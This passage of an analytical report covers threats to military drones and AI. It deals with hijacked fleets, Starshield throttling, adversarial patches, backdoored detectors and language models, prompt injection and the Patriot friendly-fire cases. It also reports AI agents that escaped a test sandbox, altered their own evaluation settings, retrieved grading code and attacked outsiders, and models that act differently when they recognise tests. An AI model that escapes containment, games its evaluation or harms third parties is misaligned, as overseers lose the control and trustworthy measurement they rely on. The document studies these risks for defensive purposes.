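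Nobody has claimed the attack. Shakirov considers Ukrainian military intelligence a reasonable guess, partly because it took credit in February 2024 for disrupting the servers of a similar Russian project.

Attackers can get in more easily through a robot that stays connected to its manufacturer. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, and studied its files and network traffic. The robot encrypts its configuration files with keys that never change, so anyone who has the keys can decrypt the files without access to the robot. It also sent sound, images and details of its movements to outside servers without notifying the user. Mayoral-Vilches then ran an AI agent on the G1 that mapped Unitree's cloud servers and prepared an attack on them.

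Mayoral-Vilches does not claim to have controlled those servers or anyone else's robot, and he had a G1 in the laboratory to dismantle. His employer, Alias Robotics, sells security for robots and benefits from alarming findings. But in the same month two other researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, published a flaw that came closer to allowing a fleet-wide takeover. Several Unitree models accepted wireless set-up commands protected by the same key in every robot. An infected robot could in principle have infected others within Bluetooth range. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems, and no such outbreak has become public.

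None of these attackers turned a fleet on its owner, but Israel did something close to that with pagers in September 2024. Its intelligence service had used front companies to sell the Lebanese group Hezbollah thousands of pagers with explosives hidden in the batteries, and then set them off almost simultaneously. The explosions injured thousands of people and killed at least 12 that day, including two children. In February 2025, Russian drone crews reported explosives hidden in donated FPV goggles. A hostile supplier of armed drones would have less to hide, because the drones already carry explosives.

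### How a speed limit grounded Ukrainian drones

Ukrainian crews steer many of their faster and longer-range drones through Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's satellite internet service Starlink. Starshield uses the Starlink satellites, and its biggest customer is the Pentagon. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces use ordinary Starlink mostly for communications, but rely on Starshield to guide interceptor drones and to strike depots and headquarters up to about 200 kilometres behind the front.

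In the early hours of October 14, terminals on fast-moving drones began losing their connection. Units at first reported different cut-off speeds because terminals dropped out only two or three minutes after exceeding the limit. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drones Were Hit by a 10-Day Starlink Speed Limit* gives the times and limits for that day. The later entries come from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Ministry of Defence records the restoration of Starlink/Starshield speed* (2026) and RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine*.

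| Date in 2026 | Highest speed at which the link held |
|---|---|
| Before October 14 | About 470 km/h |
| October 14, 1:43 a.m. | 60 km/h |
| October 14, 8:13 p.m. | 161 km/h |
| October 24 | Above 400 km/h |
| From about November 10 | 161 km/h, along the front and in occupied areas |

Ukrainian forces described Starlink dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds and said missions were cancelled, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). UNITED24 Media reported that successful strikes fell sharply that day, especially against Russian supply routes. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist who advises President Zelensky, complained that the army had received no warning. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) quotes him as arguing that the timing "cannot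 be a coincidence".

The higher limit that evening helped the slower strike drones more than the interceptors. A propeller-driven Geran cruises at around 180 kilometres an hour, so an interceptor limited to 161 would fall behind it, and Russia's newer jet-powered models are much faster. Russia launched one of its largest air attacks of the war the same day.

Nobody has accepted responsibility for the limit on Starshield. On October 15 SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the American government owns and controls Starshield, so the military or the president decides any limits. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order had come from inside the White House (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026). President Trump was then pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries and blamed the attacks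 for high fuel prices before the midterm elections. A senior official said that "no such request was ever made by the president", but the White House did not answer when Reuters asked about other officials. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had "nothing to do" with Starlink's decisions.

On October 24 Zelensky and the defence ministry announced that Starlink had returned to its earlier speeds. The same day Musk offered a new explanation, writing that Ukraine had broken the terms of the civilian Starlink service by using it for offensive drone strikes, and that SpaceX had closed that "loophole" the week before. CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* treated his statement as an admission. Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026) reported that Ukrainian officials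 disputed the accusation.

Musk's explanation that Ukraine broke the civilian terms does not justify limiting Starshield, which SpaceX built for armies and which was the main subject of Ukraine's complaint. Musk described the civilian service as open to "civilian or defensive use", but *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026) quotes terms that exclude defensive weapons as well. It is now fairly clear that SpaceX slowed at least part of the service. The claim that the White House ordered the limit on Starshield is credible, since three officials agreed on it and the denial covered only the president, but all three officials were anonymous.

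Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine. The office declined because it considered the matter contractual, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). Meduza's *Pentagon watchdog declines to investigate Starlink outages in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the office suggested the senators ask the Air Force and Space Force instead.

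Two weeks later the limit returned. A Ukrainian official told Axios that it affected 10 per cent of operations on the first day, half on the second and all on the third, according to 24 Канал's *Развивались в течение 3 дней*. A soldier near Kupiansk told Cook only that the restrictions slowed his unit, so "all" cannot mean that every drone stayed on the ground. SpaceX told Ukraine that the limit was a "technical issue" and told Axios that it had made no change. Two senators gave the company until November 30 to explain who had authorised any restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Senators Urge SpaceX to Preserve Records on Ukraine Starshield Limits* (2026).

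The speed limit looks much more like a setting that somebody chose than a technical fault, because it returned at exactly 161 kilometres an hour, or 100 miles an hour, and mainly along the front and in occupied territory. A fault is still possible. In July 2025 a software failure inside SpaceX cut off Starlink worldwide for about two and a half hours, including along the whole Ukrainian front.

The limit was in force in November, when Ukraine's prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, expected Russia to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones, 12 times as many as in August. Zelensky blamed the limit for Russian hits on electrical substations. He had a political reason to stress the damage, but an interceptor that loses contact with its operator at 161 kilometres an hour can't catch a jet-powered drone.

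Musk has written that the Ukrainian front "would collapse immediately" without Starlink, adding that this was not a threat. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, said the October speed limit affected his operations only briefly and did more harm to civilians. This doesn't refute Musk, since a speed limit is not a complete cut-off, but it suggests that the front can withstand a partial restriction better than the air defences behind it can.

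SpaceX could stop Ukraine's drones but, as far as anyone knows, could not fly them. If an army encrypts and authenticates its commands, the satellite company can block or delay them but can't forge them. A company that writes a drone's firmware has far more power, because it can change how the drone responds to a genuine command.

A drone that needs no communications link does not depend on a satellite company. Each restriction on satellite service therefore gives Ukraine another reason to let software finish attacks, or begin them, without a pilot. A supplier that restricts its service to limit an army's attacks may encourage the use of weapons that nobody can restrain after launch.

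### AI that finds software flaws

Finding a serious flaw in a device's software used to take a skilled person weeks or months, so many devices were protected because nobody thought them worth the effort. AI now does much of this work cheaply. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $150 per task.

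In January 2026 the maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts connections for a large share of the internet, fixed 12 flaws. Aisle, a company that searches code with AI, had reported all 12, although human experts had examined OpenSSL's code for decades. An army's update servers may well depend on the same kind of software.

Using a software flaw in an attack still takes more than finding it, but AI models have quickly become better at doing so. In March 2026 Anthropic and Mozilla announced that Claude had found 22 security flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. When Anthropic asked Claude to turn its findings into working attacks, the model succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. In April Anthropic repeated the test with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and got 181 working attacks.

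Flaws are harder to find in drone firmware than in a browser such as Firefox. Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code, while an enemy usually has only the compiled program from a captured drone and needs the right hardware to test an attack. But thousands of drones crash on enemy territory every month, so both armies in Ukraine have plenty of copies to study. AI makes flaws easier to find, and a flaw in one copy is normally present in all of them, so an attacker who finds one can use it against many drones.

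Defenders have the source code and can search it for flaws before they release a drone. This could help small manufacturers most, since few of Ukraine's hundreds of drone companies can afford a team of security experts. Getting the repair onto the machines is harder. If an army had 100,000 drones in storage and a technician needed five minutes to update each one, the job would take more than 8,000 hours, or over ten working days for 100 technicians. An enemy who obtains the new version can compare it with the old one, see what has changed and attack the drones that still have the flaw.

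Drones that leave the factory with current software and explode within weeks are fairly safe from this kind of takeover, because new drones with the fix soon replace the old ones. The danger is greater for large stockpiles, for ground robots that serve for months and for the servers that update them. AI is therefore likely to help armies that fix their software quickly and hurt those that buy 100,000 drones and leave them in storage.

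### Safeguards that limit the damage

Signed updates are the most important protection against a break-in like the one in Russia. The manufacturer signs each new version of the firmware with a secret key, and the drone checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key can't create signatures, so an enemy who takes a captured drone apart still can't sign an update. If the Russian volunteers' drones had required signed updates and the group had kept the secret key off its servers, the intruders couldn't have installed their own firmware even if they had controlled every server.

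A signed update can still be unsafe, because the signature only proves where it came from. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers added a backdoor to software from the American company SolarWinds before the company signed it, and about 18,000 customers installed it. In July 2024 a genuine but faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An army can reduce both dangers by having several people approve each version and by updating, say, 100 of its 10,000 drones first. If those 100 start to crash, the army can stop the update before it reaches the rest, but this test would miss a backdoor that does nothing until a certain date.

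If each drone has its own key, an enemy who captures one drone learns nothing about the other drones' keys. But headquarters then has to keep a list of 10,000 keys, and an enemy who steals the list can do as much as with one shared key. Drones in a swarm also have to recognise one another's messages, so they usually need some common key. An army can issue a new common key for each mission, so that a stolen one works only on that mission's drones.

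Buying drones from more than one supplier makes it less likely that a single failure disables the whole fleet. Suppose each supplier has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a disastrous compromise. Splitting the fleet equally between two suppliers, instead of relying on one, doubles the chance of losing at least half the drones to about 1 in 500, but cuts the chance of losing all of them to 1 in a million. Suppliers are seldom that independent, because they may use the same open-source autopilot or the same Chinese parts. A second supplier also requires more spare parts and training, a burden already familiar to Ukrainian units that operate dozens of drone models. The case for adding suppliers is strongest where an army has only one, as Ukraine does for fast satellite links.

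Expiry times make stolen keys and drones useless after a while. A drone might refuse to arm unless headquarters has renewed its permission within the past 24 hours. But an enemy who shuts down the renewal server, as the intruders did with the Russian firmware servers, grounds every drone within a day. A longer period gives the army more time to recover, but it also gives a thief more time to use a stolen key. The drone also needs a reliable clock, because spoofed satellite signals can give it a false time as well as a false position.

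Geographic limits could protect an army even after someone has taken over its fleet. If a drone cannot arm its warhead over its owner's territory, a hijacker can't use it to bomb the owner's cities. The limit has to be in a separate part of the drone that no software update can change, because new firmware can remove limits set in software. The Russian 1001 firmware was designed partly to remove the no-fly zones that DJI had programmed into its drones. Even a limit in a separate part depends on the drone's position being measured correctly, and the protected area has to change whenever the front moves.

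### Who holds the off switch

A remote shutdown lets an army stop its own machines if they malfunction or an enemy takes them over. It is also the most valuable part of the system to steal, because an enemy who obtained it could shut down the whole fleet at the moment of an attack without learning how to fly a drone or choose a target.

Whether an army should accept this risk depends on what its machines could do if hijacked. Suppose that each year there is a one in 1,000 chance of a takeover that the shutdown would stop, and a one in 200 chance that an enemy will trigger the shutdown. The shutdown is worth having only if a hijacked fleet would do more than five times as much harm as a grounded one. That is unlikely for unarmed supply robots but quite plausible for thousands of armed drones stored near the army's own cities.

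These numbers are invented, but an army can change the real ones through the way it designs its shutdown system. It can require two officers in different places to approve a shutdown, so that one stolen key is not enough to trigger it. It can also give each group of drones a separate shutdown code, and make each order lapse after an hour unless the officers repeat it. These measures reduce the damage from a false order, but they also slow down a real one. If finding the second officer takes five minutes, a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers six kilometres in that time.

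The shutdown also has to work when the drone's main software has been hijacked. If that software receives the shutdown order, the hijacker can program it to ignore the order. A small separate circuit with its own receiver would avoid this, but it would add cost and weight to a $500 drone, and jamming could still block the signal.

Foreign buyers have to consider whether the seller has kept a way to disable the weapons it sells. In March 2025, after the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine, European politicians worried that their American F-35 fighters might contain a "kill switch". The Pentagon denied it. But the United States hardly needs one, because an F-35 soon becomes much less useful without American spare parts and software updates. Buyers of cheap drones depend less on the seller for repairs, but if they can't inspect the firmware, they have to trust the seller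 about what it contains.

The content of the order matters as much as who can send it. An order to cut the motors would drop armed drones on whatever is below them, while an order that only disarms the warheads would leave the drones flying, able to return or keep watching the front. An enemy who stole the disarming order could still protect its own troops from every bomb in the air, but could not use it to drop 1,000 live bombs on a town.

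## When the AI itself is deceived or departs from its orders

A weapon can attack its own side even if nobody takes over its radio link, software updates or satellite service. An enemy may deceive its sensors, somebody may have corrupted its model before the army fielded it, or the model may depart from its orders. Russia and Ukraine both routinely use deception. In 2003, without any deception, American air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft that their system had misidentified. Researchers have built corrupted detectors in laboratories, but there is no public case of one in a weapon. In July 2026, AI agents departed from their instructions in two serious incidents, but these agents worked on computer networks and controlled no weapons.

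### Decoys

In November 2026 Russian troops were setting up mannequins in military gear beside roads in occupied Ukraine, to imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) quotes analysts who think the mannequins are probably meant to counter AI drones that find and attack targets by themselves. Russia is also getting growing numbers of inflatable models of military equipment from China to lure Ukrainian drones, according to Brüggmann's *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (2026).

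A pilot may suspect that a launcher is a decoy if no tyre tracks lead to it or its crew has not moved for an hour. A detector that judges one frame at a time uses neither clue. But a drone with a thermal camera might recognise a plastic tank as fake because the tank has no warm engine.

If a drone's software cannot distinguish a real launcher from three dummies around it, it will pick the real one a quarter of the time, so the army will need an average of four drones per hit. With $500 drones and $300 guidance modules, that raises the cost of a hit from $800 to $3,200, which is still very little for a launcher worth millions.

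Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, judges decoys by whether the enemy spends more on attacking them than they cost, and whether they give an army more freedom to act. Russia's flying decoys, which carry a lens that makes them look like armed drones on radar, cost less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs at least several hundred thousand. On the ground, a decoy can cost more than the drone that destroys it. A dummy tank that costs more than $800 is a net loss if a single FPV drone destroys it, unless it has saved a real tank or bought time.

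There is little evidence that decoys fool AI guidance, though armies hope they will. Maurin, who served in a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine, once pretended over the radio to be a soldier calling for help from a trench. Russian troops who were listening came out to check, which revealed to a Ukrainian drone that they held the position. The call deceived human listeners, and Maurin describes a similar effect on automated classifiers as a proposal, "not an observed result". He says this even though he now runs a company that makes decoys. He also expects software to recognise a decoy once developers have trained it on confirmed examples.

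People can learn to recognise decoys too. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* describes a dummy launcher that Russian troops left in plain view near much better hidden equipment. A drone crew that recognises such a dummy has a reason to search the area around it.

A trick like Maurin's could deceive software that reads messages. Russian soldiers who know that Ukraine's Griselda program reads their intercepted messages could send false ones. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in a document as if they came from its user. If a captured letter tells its reader to remove a bridge from the target list, a model might obey, though an officer would ignore the instruction.

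Most decoys only waste the attacker's weapons, but a drone can also attack its own side's vehicles if it mistakes them for the enemy's. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so a detector that recognises a T-72 cannot tell from its shape which army it belongs to. The drone has to judge by its own position, which an enemy can falsify with spoofed satellite signals. Lost navigation combined with target recognition may similarly have led a Ukrainian drone to the oil tanks at Rēzekne in Latvia.

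### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an image, object or signal designed to make an AI model misread sensor data. It exploits the way the model calculates its answer, so unlike a decoy, it doesn't have to look like anything recognizable to a person.

Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results to get a score. If someone changes every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by only about 0.1. Real networks are far more complicated, but they also add up many small contributions, so small changes that all push the score the same way can have a large effect.

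An army that uses a pattern to deceive an enemy drone's AI has to put it on or near the real object, because it can't edit the pictures in the drone's camera. The pattern has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested patterns designed to hide three cars from a detector. They first added the patterns to pictures on a computer, then printed them and filmed the cars from above.

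| Detector's confidence, as a share of its usual level | Pattern on the roof | Pattern on the ground around the car |
|---|---|---|
| Added to pictures on a computer | 27% | 14% |
| Printed, filmed from a building at about 40 metres | 20–34% | 43–75% |
| Printed, filmed from a drone at about 60 metres | 21–75% | Not reported |

The ground pattern worked best in computer tests and much less well outdoors. The roof pattern was more reliable when viewed from the building. But in the drone test, which was the most realistic, the detector's confidence was in one case still three-quarters of its usual level.

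Woo and Lee attribute the detector's failures mainly to the design of the patterns, but their results only partly support this. In tests on a computer, the roof pattern cut a standard accuracy score from 56 to 6 per cent. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20 per cent, so most of the loss came from covering part of the roof. An ordinary camouflage net might therefore provide much of the same benefit.

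The two researchers also knew everything about the detector, an old model called YOLOv3. An enemy usually knows less but can learn a lot from a captured drone, as Ukrainian specialists did in Zaporizhzhia. A pattern designed for one version of the software might stop working after the next update.

An enemy can protect its vehicles by hiding them. To turn a weapon on its owner, the enemy would have to make the owner's vehicles look hostile, and would probably need to get close enough to mark them.

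### Poisoned data and backdoors

Anyone who can change a detector's training pictures or their labels can change what it learns. If someone labels many tanks as lorries, the detector will get worse at recognising tanks, and ordinary tests will probably reveal the problem. A backdoor is much harder to find, because the detector works normally until a particular sign, called the trigger, appears.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *DETOUR* that developers commonly download a finished model and adapt it rather than train one from scratch. Whoever made the original could have hidden a backdoor in it. An enemy could use one trigger to hide its own tanks from the detector, or another to make a harmless object look like a target.

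Triggers work less well when they do not appear as they did in training. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor worked in 76 or 87 per cent of cases, depending on how they had added the trigger to the picture, but less often when the trigger was larger or smaller. In another, a trigger that made the detector label every object as a person worked only about 4 per cent of the time on average when the team tried it at 144 positions across the picture.

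This would be a serious limitation in war, because a sign on a lorry can appear at any size and anywhere in a drone's view. Liu and colleagues then developed a backdoor triggered by an ordinary mug. They report that it was 37 per cent more effective than earlier methods in the standard set-up, and 71 per cent better at working across the whole picture. But a mug is probably easier to recognise than a sign on a lorry seen from a fast-moving drone.

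Other researchers find a gap between edited pictures and real scenes. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports that research on backdoors in object detectors is still at an early stage and that triggers added by image editing work less well in the real world. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier attacks for relying on unrealistic assumptions and lacking physical tests. Their own method carried over better to real scenes.

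Language models can have backdoors too. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one in models of very different sizes, even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, which is far from making one recommend the wrong target. But the small number of documents is worrying for armies that use commercial models, because those models learn from text that almost anyone can publish.

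### How much of this applies to weapons

Attacks on AI models "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", according to DARPA's *SABER*, the web page of a programme that tests military AI. Researchers have mostly worked in laboratories, with complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025).

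Real weapons may also carry several sensors. The programme's ground vehicle has colour cameras and a laser scanner, and its drone has colour and thermal cameras. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) makes clear that attackers therefore have to consider several sensors at once. A printed pattern that confuses a colour camera won't hide a hot engine from a thermal one. But a cheap FPV drone often has only one camera, so this protection is weakest in the weapons that armies use most.

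The absence of a known attack is weak evidence of safety, because armies have only recently begun to look for weaknesses. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract under the programme in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year contract in May that includes field tests. An army that found such a weakness in an enemy's drones would also have good reason to keep it secret.

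### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on March 22, 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery had misidentified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* records that both the pilot and navigator died.

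Programmers had given the Patriot's computer very broad criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles, based on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have, and the descending Tornado fit these criteria. The minister's statement in Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, lists the criteria among the causes, along with the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment. This equipment is meant to reply automatically to a coded signal from the Patriot battery. The Tornado gave no valid reply, probably because of a power failure, though its equipment seemed normal to the crew, FlightGlobal reported.

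The battery was operating in what FlightGlobal called "autonomous mode", meaning that it lacked its own communications link to headquarters, not that it fired without its crew. FlightGlobal reports that the newly trained operators were watching up to 50 tracks and had less than a minute to decide. According to MIT Technology Review, they saw the computer's classifications as icons on a screen, so the Tornado appeared as a missile. The Register (2004) quotes a description of the crew as "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions".

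A human was in the loop, but the crew had almost nothing to check the computer's classification against. The lack of a reply from the Tornado even seemed to confirm it.

Two days later another Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 but did not fire, according to SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work*. The fighter attacked a radar in response, Fox News reported. About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot.

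The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot engagements during the invasion. This matches the 11 targets that Patriots shot down, of which two were friendly aircraft and nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties in the same campaign, or more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. Even a very low error rate was therefore dangerous, as it is with a drone's detector in a town.

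Training made this worse. Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, investigated the incidents. It concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. It also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The board called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

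### Tower 22

An air-defence crew can also mistake a hostile drone for a friendly one. On January 28, 2024, a hostile drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding dozens. An American drone was returning at the same time, and two anonymous officials suggested that the defenders had confused the two and so did not try to shoot down the attacker (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*).

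This account was preliminary. In the following weeks, The Washington Post reported that, according to an early military assessment, the defenders had probably failed to detect the drone because it flew so low. Nothing made public indicates that AI caused either mistake.

Even so, the two explanations imply different remedies. A base that cannot detect low-flying drones needs better sensors, while one that mistakes them for its own drones needs better identification. Stricter rules for firing might have saved the Tornado, but they would not have solved either problem, and they would also give a hostile drone more time to reach the base.

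### The drone that did not kill its operator

In May 2023 an American colonel, Tucker Hamilton, told a conference in London about an AI drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the operator sometimes forbade an attack, so the drone killed the operator. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Many news outlets reported this as the result of a simulation.

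The US Air Force said it had not run any such simulation, and its spokesperson called the story "a hypothetical thought experiment" (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*). The story is therefore not evidence that a drone has ever turned on its operator, even in a simulation.

The reasoning is still sound. Suppose a drone gets ten points for each missile site it destroys and finds ten sites, but its operator forbids three of the attacks. It scores 70 if it obeys, but it can score 100 if it can stop the operator from giving orders. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator would make that a bad choice, but the drone could still score 100 by destroying the tower that relays the orders. The trainers would have to anticipate every way of escaping the operator's control, or design a score that rewards obedience itself.

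To exploit the score, a real drone's software would also have to represent the operator as the cause of the lost points, have some way to interfere, and have found through training or planning that interfering raises the score.

### Two incidents with software agents

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task through many steps on its own, usually with a language model choosing what to do next. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, some of them escaped their supposedly sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026) describes two escaped agents that sought more tools to complete their task. But METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated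 on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Some agents also acted against their own developer. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI account saying that five of them ran commands on the company's research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code. This is the closest known parallel to the colonel's story, because the agents interfered with the system evaluating them.

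In a separate incident the same month, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

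An army that tests a model on the laws of war would learn little about whether it will obey them. The model may be able to explain why an attack is unlawful and then carry it out anyway.

Both tests concerned hacking, and the British one ran with internet access and without the model's usual safeguards against hacking, so it is unsurprising that the agents attacked something. It is more troubling that they attacked outsiders nobody had asked them to attack. Neither incident involved a weapon, and neither shows how often a military agent would disobey.

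### Could a weapon do the same?

The guidance software on today's drones almost certainly cannot scheme, meaning behave well under observation to pursue another aim later. Its detectors and trackers have no plan that lasts beyond the flight, no representation of their operators, and no way to write to another computer. If such a drone attacks its own troops, the likely causes are a mistake, a deception or a backdoor, and talk of rebellion would mislead investigators.

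This argument is convincing for a Molniya, whose tracker doesn't classify what it follows. It doesn't cover the software that tells drones where to go, which could eventually include agents built on the language models that armies already use. An agent that could edit a target list could redirect an attack without controlling a drone. It could change one set of coordinates, and drones or human pilots following the list would attack the new location.

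Gordon sees the July incidents and the spread of AI drones as the same danger. She does not show that the agents that broke into Hugging Face share any software with the drones over Ukraine. For now the connection is mostly an analogy, but it will become more than that if armies let agents assign targets, launch drones or approve updates.

The first military failures of this kind would probably be less dramatic than an AI killing its operator. Ukraine gives its drone units points for confirmed hits and checks their videos to prevent cheating. The units can exchange the points for equipment. Suppose an army judged a planning agent by the number of targets it recorded as destroyed. The agent could raise its score by accepting weaker evidence of destruction, just as OpenAI's agents tried to learn how their test was scored. Infantry might then advance on a gun that still worked but no longer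 appeared on the map. The agent would have harmed its own side without attacking it or intending to harm anyone.

Military agents may be safer than the ones in these incidents, because an army can give them narrower tasks, fewer permissions and no internet connection. But OpenAI also believed it had isolated its agents, and an army at war will be tempted to connect its systems, because an agent can do more with access to more systems.

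### What testing can and cannot show

Tests can measure ordinary errors well if the conditions resemble those in battle. If a drone never attacks its own side in 3,000 realistic tests, the army can be 95 per cent confident that such attacks would occur in fewer than about one in 1,000 uses. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, so a rate just below that limit would mean almost nine such attacks daily. To be equally confident of no more than one a day, the army would need about 27,000 tests without a failure, and it might have to start again after a major software update.

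Resistance to deception is harder to test, because an enemy will look for whatever the testers left out. A detector that ignores every known Russian dummy may still mistake a new one for a real target. The best test is therefore to have a team keep trying to fool the system, and DARPA's programme is meant to provide such a team.

A backdoor can go undetected through almost any number of ordinary tests. If its trigger appears by chance in one picture in a million, a test on 27,000 random pictures has less than a 3 per cent chance of including it. Developers can also inspect the training data and the model itself. But Vignard warned in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 study for the UN's disarmament research institute, that nobody could reliably trace why a neural network had produced a given result. Researchers have made progress since then, but they still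 cannot certify that a model contains no backdoor.

Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often in its scenario but more often said they were being tested. Suppose an agent breaks its rules in 10 per cent of real missions but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises four tests out of five, the testers will measure a rate of only 2 per cent.

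Vignard also pointed out that people who get used to a machine's surprising moves lose one way of noticing that something is wrong. If a drone suddenly leaves its route, its operators may assume that it has found a better one. After a weapon attacks its own side, an army might have to ground every weapon of that type until investigators establish whether the cause was a malfunction, human error or an enemy.

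Geographic limits like those that guard against a hijacked fleet could also block an attack on an army's own troops, whether the cause was a deceived detector, a corrupted model or a disobedient agent. The agent must not be able to change these limits, since OpenAI's agents changed the settings of their own test.
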